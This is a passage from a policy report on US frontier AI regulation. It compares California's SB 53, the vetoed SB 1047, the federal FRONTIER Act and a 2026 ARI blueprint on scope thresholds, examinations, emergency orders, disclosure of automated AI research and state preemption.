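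Accounts differed on what this meant for SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws like the one Illinois had just passed. But a document from Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The document from Trahan's office is the better guide to the sponsors' intent, and on that reading federal rules would have replaced SB 53.

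Advocates of a single national rule argue that AI models cross state lines and that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. TechNet, which had opposed SB 53, praised the draft for trying to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". The day after Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, objected in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that state-by-state rules for models would hurt small companies. Trahan's office said that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "can be better implemented at the federal level". In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Trahan and Obernolte wrote that the question was no longer whether anyone would govern AI, but whether Congress would build a clear framework for it.

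Other supporters wanted the override to be temporary. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argued that a time limit would let Congress take the lead without setting permanent rules for a technology that nobody fully understands yet.

The worry about small companies is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for large developers, which could face different forms and deadlines in every state that writes its own frontier law. It is stronger still for the many other state AI laws that apply to small firms. Even the working group had urged states to harmonize their rules to keep compliance costs down.

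Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, a few days before the draft came out. It also gathered thousands of petitions there with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and other groups. On June 16 it again used a letter from state legislators, as it had the previous summer. Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* says the legislators wrote the letter in partnership with ARI, and StateScoop counted 51 signers who had also signed the 2025 letter.

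This second letter overstated its case. As quoted in MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, the legislators wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That was a fair description of the 2025 moratorium, but the 2026 draft included a federal framework for catastrophic risks. The letter was more persuasive about laws on copyright, privacy and discrimination, which the draft might have overridden without replacing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

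The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. A policy director at AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was more favorable than Carson's response to the draft, but Carson still objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditors meant to oversee developers would take years to establish. He also objected that the three-year limit was gone and that loose drafting might preempt state laws that protect patients and consumers. ARI noted that the bill, unlike SB 53, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

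Carson also objected that the FRONTIER Act would let developers decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. SB 53 does the same, and it does not include the power to halt a deployment, which Carson credited to the federal bill. Carson did not make this comparison, but ARI was asking Congress for more on this point than California had enacted. The following month, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed.

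### SB 53 since January 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and neither the executive order nor the bills in Congress have displaced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had kept legislating despite Trump's warning. The federal draft uses thresholds borrowed from SB 53, which is another sign of the law's influence but not evidence that it has made any model safer.

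The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of safety incidents under SB 53 until January 2027, and the summary will combine the reports and remove names. Until it does, readers can compare the companies' published frameworks, but they have no state figures on how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the law, and told the legislature that it could not do so without extra funding.

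The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by the same January, and the computing threshold is an obvious subject for them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below 10^26 FLOP, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models could also fall below the threshold and outside the law.

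## ARI's 2026 plan for federal rules compared with SB 1047 and SB 53

On August 10, 2026, ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its fullest account of the federal rules it wants. The document is a blueprint, and ARI will not take a position on any bill until it has seen the wording. In Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Carson compared AI companies to automakers, banks and drug makers, which all have "clear rules set by the federal government". Those industries are regulated in quite different ways. The blueprint mostly follows the banking model, in which supervisors watch a firm's practices continuously, whereas a drug maker needs approval before it can sell a product.

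ARI calls the state laws that require published safety frameworks, including California's, "necessary steps", but objects that they do not guarantee that a framework is any good. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published shortly before the blueprint, argued that no existing law or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also argued that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years. The criticism of existing laws applies to SB 53, which leaves the content of a framework to the company.

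### Who the rules would cover

The blueprint would apply to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its spending test counts all of a developer's models together, whereas SB 1047's applied to each model separately. The blueprint would therefore cover a company that spent $60 million on a model above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million on smaller ones, but SB 1047 would not have.

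Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) preferred to target developers because it considered the model alone a poor unit to regulate. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) explained that today's systems get their abilities from the underlying model, the software built around it and computing power together.

ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Under its plan, a regulator would review the FLOP threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. This partly answers Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous. But ARI proposes no such review of the $100 million test, so a company that trains a dangerous model cheaply could still fall outside the rules.

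### Standards and examinations

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework that addresses five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of human control

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for that risk and why the tests are sufficient. It would also state which results trigger a response and when it would notify federal authorities. The rules would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

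So far this resembles SB 53. The main difference is that a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them regularly. Developers could advise on the standards but not write them. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next update. Under SB 1047, developers would also have been compared with one another, but by courts and case by case.

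Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private verifiers help with compliance checks, in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. For each kind of risk, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
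3. The developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

Private verifiers would take over work only for risks where the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed. The government would still do some examinations of every kind, and it alone would judge whether frameworks were adequate. To limit conflicts of interest, developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one customer.

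This arrangement avoids the gap that Carson criticized in the FRONTIER Act, where oversight would not start until a private auditing market developed. Under ARI's plan, the government would keep doing the work if that market never appeared. But it would need many experts, who are scarce. ARI calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers but gives no estimate of the cost.

### Stopping a dangerous model

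By the time ARI wrote the blueprint, the federal government was already stopping models without a settled procedure. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wrote that government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. ARI called the administration's interventions a de facto licensing scheme and proposed replacing it with written rules.

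Under those rules, only senior officials in offices named by statute could issue an emergency order. They could halt a model's development, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model from service. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force during an expedited case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". ARI does not define severe harm or say how long the fixed period is.

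ARI also thinks that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. The blueprint does not specify who could raise a dispute or how long a halt could last. Experts disagree about many safeguards, so this provision could stop more models than the emergency orders, and a strict version could work much like a licensing requirement.

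### Disclosure of automated research

The blueprint treats AI systems that do AI research as a special case, because they could accelerate every other risk and advance faster than the regulator's review cycle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for federal rules, reported early signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

Covered developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and again within four business days of any material change. ARI modelled this requirement on public companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research, the share of the AI's output that a human had examined, and an assessment of whether the reviewers could realistically keep up. Only summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight would become public. A developer could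 face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not solely for what it truthfully reported.

Compared with the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires, ARI's version would add standard measurements that the government could compare across companies.

### The place of state law

Under the blueprint, a company could satisfy a state rule by following a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. All other state laws would remain in force, and states could go further than Congress. For example, if California and Congress both required a safety framework and the federal requirement was stricter, one framework would be enough. If California gave developers 24 hours to report an imminent threat and Congress gave them a week, the California deadline would still apply. The blueprint does not specify who would decide which rule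 was more protective, and companies would probably dispute that in court.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* allowed for somewhat more preemption. In it, ARI accepted that a strong federal law might displace state rules on narrow functions such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Those rules could include parts of SB 53. But ARI wanted states to keep their full authority until such a law had been enacted and implemented.

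The federal rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them, following a review by its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office.

### How the three compare

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | ARI's blueprint (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training spending |
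| Who decides whether safety measures are adequate | The developer, then a court applying "reasonable care" | The developer | A federal regulator |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | None required | Government examiners, possibly joined by private verifiers |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on release if an unreasonable risk remains; court injunctions | None | Emergency orders, which lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
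| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff, including those working on smaller models | Protection for covered employees | Protection for people who disclose violations |
| Enforcement | State Attorney General; fines of up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | State Attorney General; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Federal penalties of unspecified size |

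ARI does not mention SB 1047 in the blueprint, and nothing in it shows that ARI borrowed from the bill. Still, the blueprint includes versions of several SB 1047 ideas that SB 53 dropped: mandatory outside checks, a legal test of whether safety measures are good enough, and a way to stop a model. It also uses SB 1047's $100 million figure, but applies it to the developer's total spending. It adds regularly updated federal standards, the phased use of private verifiers, detailed reports on automated research and an expiry date. It leaves out SB 1047's customer checks at large computing clusters and its public cluster, CalCompute.

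The section on whistleblowers has surprisingly little detail, given that Carson had singled out SB 1047's whistleblower protections after the veto. It would protect only people who disclose violations, a narrower test than SB 1047's. ARI may be leaving the details to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which in September it urged the Senate to pass.

### One developer under each regime

Suppose a developer has $400 million in annual revenue and spends $150 million this year on computing power to train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

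SB 1047 would have covered the model, since it exceeds both thresholds. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down. It would also have had to assess the model before release, hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained, hire an auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached $15 million the first time and $45 million after that.

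SB 53 requires much less of this company because its revenue is below $500 million. The company must publish a transparency report before release, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. It would have to publish a safety framework and include an assessment of catastrophic risk in its transparency report only if its revenue passed that threshold. A well-funded startup with little revenue can therefore train a very large model under SB 53's lighter rules.

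The blueprint has no revenue threshold, so the developer would face all of its requirements: a framework that meets federal standards, government examinations, incident reports and quarterly filings on automated research. But if the developer spent less than $100 million on training over the following year, the rules would apparently stop applying to it, even if customers were still using the model. SB 1047's duties would have continued because they applied to the model itself.

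### Responses and objections

Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the blueprint, although its disclosure idea received some attention. In late October, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) connected ARI's proposal with a federal task force under Jay Clayton that was working out the government's relationship with developers. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) presented it as a way for officials to better see a potentially accelerating cycle of models helping to build new ones. The main objections come from people writing about similar plans.

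Some doubt that anyone can define the rules clearly enough. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry, asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as AI improving itself, and who would decide whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would decide. The plan's disclosure rules also need less precise definitions than a ban would, because a borderline case only adds a line to a report.

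The science of testing is a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warned that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Lofgren had made much the same objection to SB 1047. ARI would have examiners inspect a company's practices as well as test its models, and would revise the standards as the science improved. Inspectors can catch a company that skipped its tests, but they cannot tell whether a model is safe if nobody has a reliable test for the danger, and ARI has no good answer to that problem.

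Companies and their allies also worry about regulators intervening before any harm occurs. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic liked SB 1047's link between liability and safety protocols but was concerned that the bill's audits preserved some "pre-harm enforcement". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the company's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. ARI's "severe harm" wording could allow earlier action but is less predictable for developers. On October 19, ARI's *News* page said Anthropic's text raised concerns about safety standards, assurance and preemption.

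ARI defends emergency powers by arguing that courts and fixed criteria would restrain officials who are already intervening without either. This argument is persuasive as a comparison with the events of June. Congress was also considering such powers by September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and authority to block unsafe models. Unlike ARI, the negotiators would also have overridden state AI laws.

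The libertarian Cato Institute takes the opposite view from ARI on state law. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must replace state rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. ARI's equivalence rule would remove some duplicate paperwork, but a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rule on every point. ARI accepts that burden so that states can respond when Congress does not.

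Others would rely more on the industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described growing interest in a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. In October the White House and several AI companies announced a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

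In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had already rejected voluntary rules as a substitute for law, writing that company commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The blueprint would also bar private verifiers from making rules, so that they could not become a self-regulating guild.

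The next Congress may be more receptive. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the technology group Chamber of Progress was looking to the Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027. But Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
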